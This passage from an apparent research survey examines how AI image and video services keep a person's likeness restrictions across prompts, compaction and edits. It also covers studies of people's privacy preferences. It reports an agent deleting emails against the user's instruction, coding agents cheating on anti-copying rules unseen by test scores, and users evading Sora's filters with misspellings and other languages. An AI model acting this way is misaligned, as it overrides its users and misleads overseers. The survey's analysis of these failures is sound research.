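Kang and Lin wrote 50 test prompts for each of eight types of prohibition. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, looked at frames from each video and decided whether the forbidden thing was there. These are the percentages of videos with a violation:

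| Type, with an example | Mochi alone | With a negative prompt | With NEGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object ("no vehicles") | 68 | 74 | 64 |
| Object that might appear later ("no ski tracks appearing") | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Implied exclusion ("only natural elements") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several absent objects ("no students, no teacher, and no books") | 90 | 78 | 52 |
| Object present but unused ("holding a phone but not using it") | 30 | 42 | 10 |
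| Matter of degree ("not fully occupied") | 14 | 30 | 10 |
| Double negation ("not unlit") | 10 | 26 | 0 |
| Negation of one part ("a student who is not paying attention") | 28 | 34 | 0 |
| Average | 36 | 42 | 23 |

The average improved a lot, but hardly any of that came from the simplest case, one absent object, where the difference between 68 and 64 percent is two videos out of 50. Oddly, the method did much better with several absent objects than with one, a result worth repeating with more prompts. Two other video models, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, had average violation rates of 44 and 38 percent, so the problem isn't limited to Mochi. Kang and Lin didn't measure their method's effect on those models, and they write that adapting it takes more than matching the guidance scale.

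The negative prompt did worse on average than Mochi with only the written prohibition. This is a reason not to assume that Ana's rules can simply go in the negative-prompt field, although the evidence is mixed. An object detector gave lower confidence scores for the forbidden objects in the negative-prompt videos than in any others, which conflicts with GPT-4o's ratings. But those videos also matched their prompts less well and scored lower on visual quality, so Ben would have some reason to complain whichever measure is right.

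The software that picked out the forbidden part of the prompt also determined what GPT-4o looked for, so its mistakes could go unnoticed. As a check, 50 people compared the method with the three video models on eight prompts, and the method got 77.5 percent of the votes for best video. With so few prompts, the vote is better evidence that the method outperforms the models than of how much it does.

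The row that applies to Ana depends on how the operator words her rule. She forbids holding alcohol but allows a bottle on somebody else's table, so the closest row is the one for a phone that nobody uses. If the operator shortens her rule to "no alcohol", it becomes a rule about an absent object, which Mochi broke about twice as often. Neither figure is an estimate for Ana, because Kang and Lin's prompts don't involve any particular person's likeness. GPT-4o also saw only a sample of frames, so it could miss a glass of champagne that appears for one second.

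### Newer image models

The models in these tests are no longer the best available. Two benchmarks from October 2026 cover newer closed models, but neither has a separate score for prohibitions.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) uses very difficult prompts. Under strict scoring, Google's Nano Banana Pro got 23.9 points, compared with 5.5 for the original Nano Banana. The original is Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, the model that Gautam and colleagues tested. Nano Banana Pro was also among the best at counterfactual instructions, which ask for a scene that goes against what is normal. A rooftop party where nobody drinks is a mild example. Newer models are therefore probably better at prohibitions than the 2026 results above imply, but it is unclear by how much.

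*MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests models that combine several reference pictures, as a service might do to put Ana and her colleagues in the same image. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highest, with 88.8 points. The closed models generally followed instructions well but scored lower on leaving everything else unchanged. The paper suggests that even strong models may copy the wrong details. For example, a model might put the beer from Tom's reference picture in Ana's hand or leave out her glasses, even if no one mentioned the beer or the glasses.

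### Rewriting the prompt and checking the result

These benchmarks measure the output for a given prompt. A video service can also change the prompt before generation and inspect the video afterwards, and either step could matter more than the choice of model.

The obvious way to rewrite a prohibition is as a request. Given Ana's rules and Ben's prompt, a language model could write "Ana, wearing eyeglasses, raises a glass of orange juice", so that the word "alcohol" never reaches the text encoder. ("Eyeglasses" is safer than "glasses", which an image model could draw as drinking glasses in a party scene.) Judging by the colour results in *NegT2IBench*, replacing "a non-red cup" with "a blue cup" would raise accuracy from about 31 to 85 percent, if "a blue cup" is as easy as other positive colour prompts.

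Rewriting would probably help less with alcohol, because a blue cup can't also be red all over, but a woman with orange juice in one hand can have champagne in the other. The rooftop party also still makes champagne likely. Rewriting also makes choices for the requester. If Ben wanted Ana to dance with both hands free, adding the juice needlessly changes a request that her rules allow.

Some closed products may already use a language model to rewrite prompts before passing them to the image model, as OpenAI's did for DALL-E 3. If so, the rewriting could account for part of the lead that GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image have over open models. Gautam and colleagues tested the closed systems from outside, so their results can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of the image model. An operator who controls both models could do so by running the same requests with and without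 rewriting.

Checking the finished video works even when nobody foresaw the champagne, but how well it works depends on the model that made the video. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of violations and raises no false alarms, and the service makes new videos until one passes. If the model breaks the rule 64 percent of the time, as Mochi did with NEGATE for absent objects, then about 15 percent of the videos that reach Ben still break it, and the service makes an average of 2.4 videos for each one it delivers. If the model breaks the rule 5 percent of the time, about 0.5 percent of the videos that reach him break it.

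This assumes the attempts are independent. If the model associates rooftop parties with champagne strongly enough, every attempt at Ben's video could fail, and the service would have to rewrite his prompt or refuse.

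## Experiments on persistence across turns, summaries and edits

Ben will rarely keep the first version of a video. He asks for softer light, then more skyline, then a party hat, and Ana's rules apply to every new version. Most of the experiments so far tested a single answer or picture, so they can't show whether a model that follows a rule at the start still follows it ten requests later.

A rule can drop out of the text the model receives. The model can also stop following a rule that is still in the text. Or the work can move to another tool or person that never received the rule. Ben sees the same champagne glass in each case, but each needs a different fix.

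### Summaries that leave out the rule

When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many products have a language model summarise it and then continue from the summary alone, a process called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects "side constraints", a user's lasting instructions about how to carry out a task, in *Lost in Context Compaction*. For example, a user asks for an email to Sarah and adds that from now on the model must show drafts before sending anything. Removing the side constraint would leave the task the same but make more ways of doing it acceptable.

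The first experiment was modelled on a real incident in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. The user in the experiment asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the model never deleted emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted them without approval in 30 sessions.

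The summary kept the constraint in 25 sessions, two of which ended in a deletion. It dropped the constraint in the other 75, and 28 of those ended in a deletion. Losing the constraint clearly made deletion more likely, but an operator who looked only at deletions would have missed the 47 sessions that lost it and deleted nothing.

For a larger test, called CONPACT, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 150 long histories, 50 each from chats, tool use and web research. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries were on average 182 times shorter. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries checked.

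On average, the constraint survived 17 percent of the time, but hardly any individual method had a rate close to that. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost no constraints, because the constraint was usually in the first message. With one of its two summarising prompts, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of constraints in research histories but 6.7 percent in chats.

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub bug reports and feature requests, along with the histories of the agents that worked on them. None of the six compactors (the programs or models that shorten the history) kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. The six were simple methods and open models and didn't include GPT-5.4-mini, so the result doesn't show how many constraints the best available summarisers would keep.

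To measure whether a lost constraint changed behaviour, they gave the model a choice between one compliant and one non-compliant action. They then calculated how much of the constraint's possible effect had survived:

effective retention = (C − C₀) / (C₁ − C₀)

For gpt-oss-120b's best summaries of tool-use histories, compliance after compaction was 60.7 percent. It was 46.1 percent when nobody ever stated the constraint and 98.4 percent when the constraint came straight after the summary. About 28 percent of the constraint's effect therefore survived compaction (14.6 of 52.3 percentage points).

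The baseline C₀ makes a big difference here. In the GitHub histories, compliance after compaction was 80 to 86 percent, even with a compactor that kept less than 1 percent of the constraints. Those agents had worked under the constraints from the beginning, so their histories may have led them to comply even when the constraints themselves were gone. There was no constraint-free version to compare with.

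### Wording, position and a separate list

Users can make a summary slightly more likely to keep a constraint by how they phrase it. These are the percentages of constraints that gpt-oss-120b kept when it summarised tool-use histories using Anthropic's prompt or the Pi prompt, which the agent software OpenClaw uses. Only the Pi prompt has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Words added to the constraint | Anthropic's prompt | Pi prompt |
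|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 24.4 |
| "For the rest of this session" | 18.5 | 36.3 |
| "This is an important constraint" | 22.0 | 38.3 |
| Both | 24.1 | 37.1 |

The position of a constraint mattered more. With the Pi prompt, summaries kept 36 percent of constraints from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message before compaction. When the history was half as long, summaries kept 59 percent of constraints from the first message, while the share kept from the last message hardly changed. Wang and colleagues infer that a constraint is more likely to survive when it is close to the instruction to summarise. Repeating a constraint also helped, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

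Adding one instruction to the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in the chats from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for one model and from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for another, but the summaries still lost most of the constraints.

Keeping constraints in a separate list worked far better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, rewrites any lasting instruction as a single sentence and adds it to a list outside the conversation. After each compaction, the software appends the list to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of constraints, and compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The model did worst on constraints about actions, such as not sending emails, capturing 88 percent of them. It took at most 13 seconds to read all the user messages in a 100,000-token history.

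### Good scores after the rules have gone

Most of the compactors in CONPACT were fairly weak models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones on long programming tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write its own version of a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. The task prompt has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

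| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The models left out these rules even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Losses also compounded, because each summary draws on the previous one and a lost rule is not restored. Across the models, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. This compounding probably exaggerates the gap between Codex and Opus somewhat, because at the lowest token limit Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about five, so more of Codex's summaries came late in a run.

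The task scores showed almost none of this. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lower limit and twice at the higher one. Codex scored worse with frequent compaction on another benchmark, but not on ProgramBench, where it lost nearly all the rules.

Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets what it has built can check its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation. The score is the share of tests that the finished program passes, and a program can pass them even if the agent has forgotten every rule. A video service that judged its edits by Ben's satisfaction would also miss broken rules, since he might rate the champagne toast highly.

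In these runs, agents started cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules doesn't explain when the cheating began. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

The study also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, far more than in the GitHub histories. Differences in coding software and models may account for some of the gap, but the type of constraint mattered too. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of descriptions of what to build, 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work, and 36.8 percent of limits on what the agent could change or do. In the GitHub set, 89 of the 126 constraints came from paragraphs with words such as "don't", "can't" or "never".

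Ana's bans on alcohol and politics resemble the limits, while her glasses rule is closer to a description of what to build. If a service loses all three rules halfway through Ben's edits, an editor that changes only what Ben asks for will still keep the glasses because they are visible in the latest version, but nothing in a picture without alcohol shows that alcohol is forbidden.

### Still in the context, but no longer followed

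CONPACT also measured compliance without compaction, when the constraint was still in the full history some 100,000 tokens back. Gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant action 59 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the source of the history, compared with 46 to 51 percent with no constraint. Keeping the rule in context therefore produced less than half of the possible improvement.

The distant constraint had little effect on two smaller models. In tool-use histories, it raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's compliance from 44.5 to 45.7 percent and Gemma-4-E4B's from 37.9 to 39.3 percent. Both complied more than 99 percent of the time when the constraint came right after a summary, so they could understand it. Larger recent models probably make better use of long contexts. The two-option format may also have slightly understated compliance, because gpt-oss-120b did somewhat better on six of the constraints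 when it could write freely and call tools.

Kariyappa and Suh had similarly found that, in far shorter conversations, some models increasingly overlooked a formatting rule as more exchanges followed it. The fix in both cases is to put the rule next to the request, though this isn't completely reliable. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction.

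### A rule for the whole editing session

Image editing adds a complication because each edit starts from a picture that may already contain a mistake. *Edit-R2* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MICE-Bench, a benchmark of 720 sessions with three edits each. In half of them, the user sets a rule for the whole session, such as requiring all added objects to be red. The other half test whether the model understands words like "it" in later instructions.

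The benchmark accounts for how often a model would satisfy a rule without applying it. If the rule requires brown, the session adds something like a vase or an umbrella, so that a model that no longer applies the rule will probably get the colour wrong. A log would be unsuitable because it would be brown anyway.

Under a measure called global awareness, an edit succeeds if it carries out the current instruction and respects the session's rule, or resolves the pronoun correctly. Each percentage below covers only sessions that had succeeded up to that point.

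| Model | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | All three, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 61.3 | 59.9 | 52.8 | 19 |
| Edit-R2 | 50.7 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 17 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 60.0 | 46.3 | 52.4 | 15 |
| BAGEL | 44.7 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 8 |

BAGEL's figures look steady from one edit to the next, but only about one session in 12 passed all three edits. These figures include the pronoun sessions and also count an edit as failed if it puts a red vase in the wrong place, so they are not violation rates for the colour rules. The judge was a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Its verdicts matched people's 81.5 percent of the time, so a fair number of individual verdicts are wrong.

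Ye and colleagues attribute part of the problem to images filling the context. Each image takes up many tokens, so a short rule from the first turn becomes a small and distant part of what the model processes. Measurements inside BAGEL showed that the model gave less weight to earlier instructions as the session went on.

Their method, also called Edit-R2, has the model rewrite each instruction before drawing, so that "add a hat" becomes "add a red hat". They trained BAGEL to rewrite and draw together, with a reward based on the finished picture. Success on the third edit rose from 43.6 to 59.0 percent. For Ana's alcohol rule, the rewritten instructions should name another drink rather than add "no alcohol" to every edit.

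### Four edits with GPT Image 2

*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models in a similar test. Its section on persistent constraints has 50 sequences of four edits. In one, the user asks at the start for silver as the material, and later edits have to keep to it. A vision-language model sees the whole sequence and gives each turn two scores from 0 to 10, one for following instructions and one for keeping the rest of the picture consistent.

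These are the scores of OpenAI's GPT Image 2, with its scores from a separate test of ordinary edits for comparison:

| Test and score | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent constraint, instructions | 9.36 | 9.28 | 8.30 | 7.82 |
| Persistent constraint, consistency | 9.36 | 9.42 | 8.84 | 7.72 |
| Ordinary edits, instructions | 9.02 | 8.66 | 8.65 | 8.62 |
| Ordinary edits, consistency | 8.72 | 8.62 | 8.07 | 7.82 |

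Consistency declined in both tests. The score for following instructions fell by 1.5 points when a constraint had to persist and by 0.4 when none did, which suggests that having to remember the constraint made the task harder. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sequences and the judge saw the full history only in the first.

The scoring rule makes these averages easy to misread. If either score falls below 6, the failing turn keeps its score, but both scores count as zero on every later turn. An average of 7.82 could therefore mean that all 50 sequences were still going and scored about 8, or that 41 scored about 9.5 and nine had already failed. At most ten can have failed before the fourth turn, because with 11 at zero the average couldn't have exceeded 7.80 even if the other 39 had perfect scores.

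ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite did better, with 8.68 for instructions on the fourth turn, while BAGEL scored 3.00. Chen and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings and found much the same order of models in both. This agreement supports the ranking more than the exact cut-off at 6.

They left five editors out of this test, including FLUX.2-klein-9B and a version of Qwen-Image-Edit, because these receive only the latest picture and the current instruction. Such editors could satisfy a constraint from the first turn only by luck or by copying what is already in the picture. To get around this, Ye and colleagues gave Qwen-Image-Edit the original picture and all the instructions so far. Its success rate still fell from 52.8 percent on the first edit to 20.8 percent on the third, so a longer prompt may not be enough for an editor built for single requests.

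### A face that changes a little each time

Some losses are too gradual to trace to a single edit. In *AnchorEdit*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied identity drift, in which small changes to a person or object build up as each output becomes the next input. Their model always keeps the original picture and the most recent versions in its context. In sequences of more than eight edits, adding the original to the two latest versions raised the success rate from 33.5 to 40.3 percent. Keeping four recent versions raised it to 42.7 percent.

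The benchmark has only 50 sequences, and a sequence fails only when a score drops below 3 out of 10, which is a lenient threshold. It doesn't include a rule set by a user. But drift could easily affect Ana's glasses, whose frames might get thinner with each edit until they disappeared. Keeping her stored likeness as a fixed reference should help with that, provided she is wearing glasses in it. It wouldn't help with alcohol, which usually appears in a single edit. Drift could also make her face harder for software to recognise while her colleagues still recognise her easily. A service that relied on face recognition to find her rules might then stop applying them.

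Checking after every edit can stop a mistake from spreading. *IMAGAgent* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three vision-language models critique each result and the editor tries again if the score is too low. If it runs out of attempts, it continues with the highest-scoring one. That is reasonable for a flaw such as a crooked bench, but if every attempt shows Ana with champagne, the service should restore Ben's previous version instead.

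### Ten edits at 95 percent

If a rule survives each edit with probability s, and the edits are independent, it survives n edits with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.95 and ten edits:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A service that does well on single edits would therefore break the rule at least once in four out of ten sessions. To follow the rule through all ten edits in 95 percent of sessions, it would need to follow it on about 99.5 percent of individual edits.

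Real edits aren't independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the result. One reason is that sessions differ. Suppose nine sessions in ten are set in a library and never have a violation, while the tenth is set at a rooftop party and has a 50 percent chance of a violation at each edit. The average success rate on the first edit is still 95 percent, but about 90 percent of sessions get through all ten edits, because all the violations happen at the party.

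Compaction has the opposite effect, because if the summary after the sixth edit leaves out the rule, the model makes the remaining four edits without it, even if it followed the rule reliably in the first six. Some requests are also riskier than others. A request for softer light is unlikely to lead the model to add a drink, but "make it more festive" may well do so.

Mistakes also carry over. If a champagne glass is already in the picture, an editor that is good at preserving everything Ben didn't mention will keep it. The same ability helps a compliant picture stay compliant, because eyeglasses already on Ana's face tend to stay there.

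On MSE-Bench, an older benchmark with five edits per sequence, AnchorEdit's success rates from the first edit to the fifth were 95.0, 73.7, 70.7, 62.3 and 56.7 percent. If a failed sequence stays failed, 78 percent of the remaining sequences survived the second edit and 96 percent survived the third. Because survival can vary this much between edits, an operator should test whole sessions of realistic length rather than extrapolate from a test of single edits.

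### Keeping Ana's rules outside the conversation

All these studies tested constraints that the requester had set. None of the experiments measured how well a third person's rules persist.

This also affects how to build the registry. CONPACT's registry collects constraints from the user's messages. Here the user is Ben, so it would never find Ana's rules, and it might record "Ana is fine with champagne from now on" as a lasting instruction. A likeness service should take Ana's rules from her own account and ignore anything Ben writes about them.

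If the service retrieves a person's restrictions again for every generation, compaction can no longer remove them, and a rule that the person changes this afternoon applies to the user's next edit. This is a fairly easy fix for services like Sora, which already stored people's restrictions with their likeness. If the service retrieved the rules only once, when the conversation starts, compaction could remove them like anything else in the conversation.

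Retrieving the rules and placing them next to each request should help a lot, judging by CONPACT, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows them. The agent in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails just after reading that it shouldn't, and an image model can receive "no alcohol" in full and still draw a beer.

Retrieval also doesn't help when the work passes to a model or app that doesn't receive the rules. The language model may have Ana's rules in its context but send the image editor only "add party drinks". Agents that split a job among helper agents, each with its own context, create more such handovers, which Salle and colleagues left to future work. The operator can fix handovers inside its own product by attaching the rules to every call. But if Ben downloads the video and sends it to Marta, who edits it in another company's app, that app has no access to Ana's account.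 It could look her up in a consent registry if she has registered and the company has chosen to check.

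## Studies of what people mean by their restrictions

Most of the experiments so far tested things the experimenters knew in advance, such as whether a vase is brown. They have no such answers for Ana's ban on political commentary. If she jokes on the rooftop that the mayor will finally have time to learn to cook, one viewer will hear a harmless joke about retirement and another will hear a comment on the election. Both readings fit the words, but only Ana can say whether the joke breaks the rule, because the rule is hers.

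Several judges can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong about what Ana wants. She may have written something other than what she wants, or the model may interpret her sentence differently than she meant it. She may also not know what she thinks until she sees the video. The closest research compares models' decisions with people's own decisions about privacy.

### Eight minutes of writing for four points of agreement

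In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested rules written in free text. They asked 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States to describe what they were comfortable sharing, which took a median of 8.3 minutes. The same people then made 14,682 decisions about whether particular apps should have access to data and features such as their camera, contacts and location. GPT-4o decided the same cases, with and without each person's statement.

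The model matched people's decisions 66.5 percent of the time without the statement and 70.4 percent with it. The effect on individuals ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. In the extreme cases the researchers examined, people who gained had tended to write strong statements and then act on them. Some of those who lost had written equally strong statements and then done the opposite, so the model matched their decisions less often when it relied on what they wrote.

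The decisions may not have been a better guide than the statements. Participants later saw some of the model's decisions along with its reasons. In the 611 cases where they had originally disagreed with the model about whether to grant access, they sided with it 49 percent of the time and against it 42 percent. They changed their minds more often when the model had been stricter than they were (60 percent) than when it had been more permissive (27 percent).

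Some of this may be persuasion, since participants had just read an argument for the model's side and none for their own. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much. A likeness service would have the same problem. If it explained to Ana why the cooking joke wasn't political, it might correct a hasty reaction or talk her out of a fair complaint.

### Predicting a verdict from earlier ones

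Another approach is to learn from a person's past decisions instead of a written rule. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) used two existing surveys about sharing data from smart-home assistants (500 people) and student records (302 people). For each person, they treated 60 answers as known and predicted another ten.

In their method, called ARIEL, a language model first ranks things like types of data by sensitivity and recipients by how much the person trusts them. A fixed rule then compares the new request with earlier ones that differ from it in at most one respect. If someone let a bank have their full social security number, ARIEL infers that the bank may also have part of it. If they refused a less risky request, ARIEL refuses the new one. When earlier answers conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. The person decides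 when there is no majority or no comparable request.

The same logic could apply to Ana. If she has approved a sketch in which she calls the mayor lazy, she will presumably accept one about late buses.

The researchers scored approvals with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's approvals that were right) and recall (the share of the requests the person approved that the model approved too):

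F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On student records, GPT-5 scored 74.0 percent when it simply read the 60 earlier answers and 84.8 percent with ARIEL. But ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and returned the other 47 percent to the person. GPT-5 without ARIEL already scored 82.0 percent on the requests ARIEL decided, so about three quarters of the improvement came from leaving out the hard cases. Identifying hard cases is useful, but someone who still has to answer nearly half the requests may find the assistant of little use. On the smart-home data, ARIEL returned 24 percent of the requests.

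Flemings and colleagues also examined 20 mistakes by each method, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model reasoned freely from the earlier answers, 14 of its 20 mistakes came from treating two things as equivalent when the person didn't, such as housemates and close friends. Ten of ARIEL's mistakes came from a wrong ranking, often because a type of recipient had appeared only once or twice. In another five, the person's answers contradicted each other.

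Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, showed 205 Americans vignettes (short made-up scenarios) about training a personal assistant and asked which data the assistant could share with which tools. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their other answers and from the suggestions of a second program, which looked for people with similar preferences.

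The predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. The system wrongly granted 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused and wrongly refused 14.8 percent of those they had allowed. This is better than chance, but the test was fairly easy. It counted only "always share" and "never share" answers and left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which were presumably the closest ones. About 69 percent of the remaining answers were permissions, so a program that granted every request would have been right that often.

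Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system scored 66.9 percent, slightly worse than always saying yes. Including decisions from one to four earlier scenarios raised the score to 77.7 percent. The system did worst with people whose choices varied a lot from topic to topic, and for one of them it was right 49 percent of the time.

All three studies concern requests by an app or a person's own assistant to use that person's data, not the use of a likeness in somebody else's video. A data request has only a few parts, such as the type of data and the recipient, whereas a video can show almost anything. People who share data also usually get something in return, such as a restaurant booking, while Ana gets little from Ben's video beyond amusement. The accuracy figures therefore can't serve as estimates for a likeness service, but the finding that people's written preferences often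 differ from their decisions seems more likely to apply.

### Judging what someone else shares about you

One study did put people in roughly Ana's position. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 169 Americans judge messages that disclosed private information. Depending on the group, participants imagined sending the message, receiving it or, in some scenarios, being the person it described. In half of the groups, an AI agent sent the message on the sender's behalf.

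Each scenario had nine versions of the message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how easily a reader could identify the person. In one scenario, the message began as "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version named the friend as Emily and mentioned her support group and first therapy session.

In 72 percent of the 1,650 sets of answers, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others. A single yes-or-no setting would have been wrong about at least one version in each of those sets. Two people with the same role and scenario agreed on an average of only 59 percent of the versions, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. One person's answers in two different scenarios matched 64 percent of the time, but the situations differed, so the mismatches don't mean that people contradicted themselves.

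People who imagined being described in a message were no stricter overall than people who imagined sending it. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that requesters aren't generally careless about others. But a requester could be as strict on average as the person described and still disagree with them about what a restriction allows. The low agreement between individuals is a good reason not to let the requester, or a panel of strangers, decide what that person meant.

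### What Sora users and performers have said

*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) studied 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. The study used videos with at least ten comments and excluded very short comments. Two researchers sorted the rest into themes.

When these users talked about ownership, they mostly meant their prompts. They warned each other that people would steal a good prompt, and they accused those who remixed their videos of copying. Some complained that OpenAI's moderation was inconsistent or opaque, and others shared ways around the prompt filters, such as misspellings, emojis and other languages. Many also discouraged others from misusing images of real people.

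The comments reveal more about requesters like Ben than about people like Ana. Nobody asked the commenters what limits they would set on their own likeness, and the sample can't show how common any of these views were. But the comments do suggest that some requesters would try to get around a restriction while others would help enforce it.

Performers have had more reason to think about conditions. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, whose worries included the use of their voices in erotic content, offensive political messages and memes. The actors set conditions mainly through contract clauses about AI. One actor's agent asked a client to confirm that it wouldn't use the recordings for AI. The client refused to confirm anything, so the actor and agent turned down the job.

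Many actors don't have an agent to ask that question. Auditions are riskier still, because actors hand over a recording before there is a contract and rely on what one called "an unspoken agreement". Once actors deliver a recording, they have no effective way to find out what happens to it.

In December 2025, members of the British performers' union Equity voted on whether they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote* reports that 99.6 percent said yes. Screen Daily reports a turnout of 75 percent of the 7,746 eligible film and television performers. The vote was not binding, according to IBC, and took place during negotiations with the producers' association. It shows that performers strongly want conditions, but not which uses they would accept with those conditions in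 place.

*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) calls for ways to track, update and retract consent to voice cloning. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), Deaf participants who helped design a speech tool worried about how companies would store and use their cloned voices, and proposed explicit consent and accountability for misuse. Neither these studies nor the interviews with voice actors had people write a restriction and then judge outputs against it, which would be the most direct way to learn what they mean by it.

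### Free text or fixed categories

An operator can let people write their own restrictions or have them choose from a list. Free text can express conditions that nobody at the company thought of, such as Ana's rule about comedy and her accent.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to build a personal comment filter: describing unwanted comments to a language model in free text, writing keyword rules, and labelling examples. The 37 participants, who had no programming experience, each marked 100 YouTube comments as ones to keep or remove. They then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each method.

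The descriptions caught the most unwanted comments, with recall 23 points higher than the keyword rules and 21 points higher than the labelled examples. Precision was about the same as with keywords. On average, participants came within 5 percent of their best F1 score in five minutes, and further rewriting helped little. They found descriptions easiest when their preferences were clear and general, and examples easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it. Examples may therefore suit Ana's accent rule, since she can probably recognise mockery more easily than she can describe it.

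Fixed categories are easier to check consistently because the operator can test one filter for everyone, as with Sora's Strict mode. If the filter fails for one user, fixing it helps everyone who chose that category. A rule that only Ana has written may apply to a handful of requests a year, which is too few to measure its error rate reliably.

But a consistent filter may still define politics more narrowly than Ana does, as OpenAI's did. A longer list of categories would help, up to a point. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, identified 82 distinct risks from synthetic voices, using incident databases, Reddit discussions and 1,067 reports from individuals. Few people would work through a form with a checkbox for each risk. RSL Media's registry is at the other extreme, with three levels.

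### Restating the rule with examples

A mixed design would start from Ana's own sentence, "no political commentary". The service shows her a few borderline cases in which she complains about the buses, jokes about the mayor's cooking, or stands silently next to a campaign poster, and she marks each one as acceptable or not. The service then restates her rule, perhaps as "no opinions about politicians or elections, but complaints about public services are fine", and she confirms or corrects it. The service stores her sentence, the restatement and her verdicts, and gives all three to the model and the judge.

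Many participants in the study by Wang and colleagues did something similar on their own, expanding their descriptions with comments that the filter had got wrong. The results of Wu and colleagues also suggest that a few decisions can help a lot. But when Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of each person's decisions along with the written statement, agreement fell by about one point. Wrong permissions fell by 5 to 7 points, but wrong refusals rose by 7 to 8. Groschupp and colleagues picked the eight decisions at random, and borderline cases might teach a model more. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that examples will make the model more accurate rather than just more cautious.

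Ana should give her verdicts before she sees the service's own interpretation, because otherwise she might accept it just because it sounded reasonable. It would also be better to describe the examples in words or show them with an invented person, so that the service doesn't have to make the videos she is about to forbid.

### What to do when a case is still unclear

No set of examples will cover everything Ben might ask for. When the service can't determine whether a video breaks Ana's rule, it has three main options.

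| Option | What can go wrong | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The video was fine | Ben, and Ana too if she wanted such videos |
| Ask Ana | She is busy, asleep or tired of being asked | Ben waits, and Ana has to do the work |
| Allow the video and notify Ana | The video breaks her rule | Ana, especially if others have already seen or copied it |

The best choice depends on how likely a violation is and how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that Ana would call the video a violation. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs 1, a violation that gets through costs 9, and a question to Ana costs 0.3, including Ben's wait. The expected costs are:

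allow: 9p
refuse: 1 − p
ask: 0.3

With these numbers, the service should allow the video if p is below about 0.03, refuse if it is above 0.7, and ask in between. The harm assigned to each outcome is invented, and Ana and Ben would probably disagree about it. An operator that earns money from videos also has a reason to set the harm of a violation too low. It would be fairer to let Ana choose a default for each rule, perhaps refusing for alcohol and asking for comedy.

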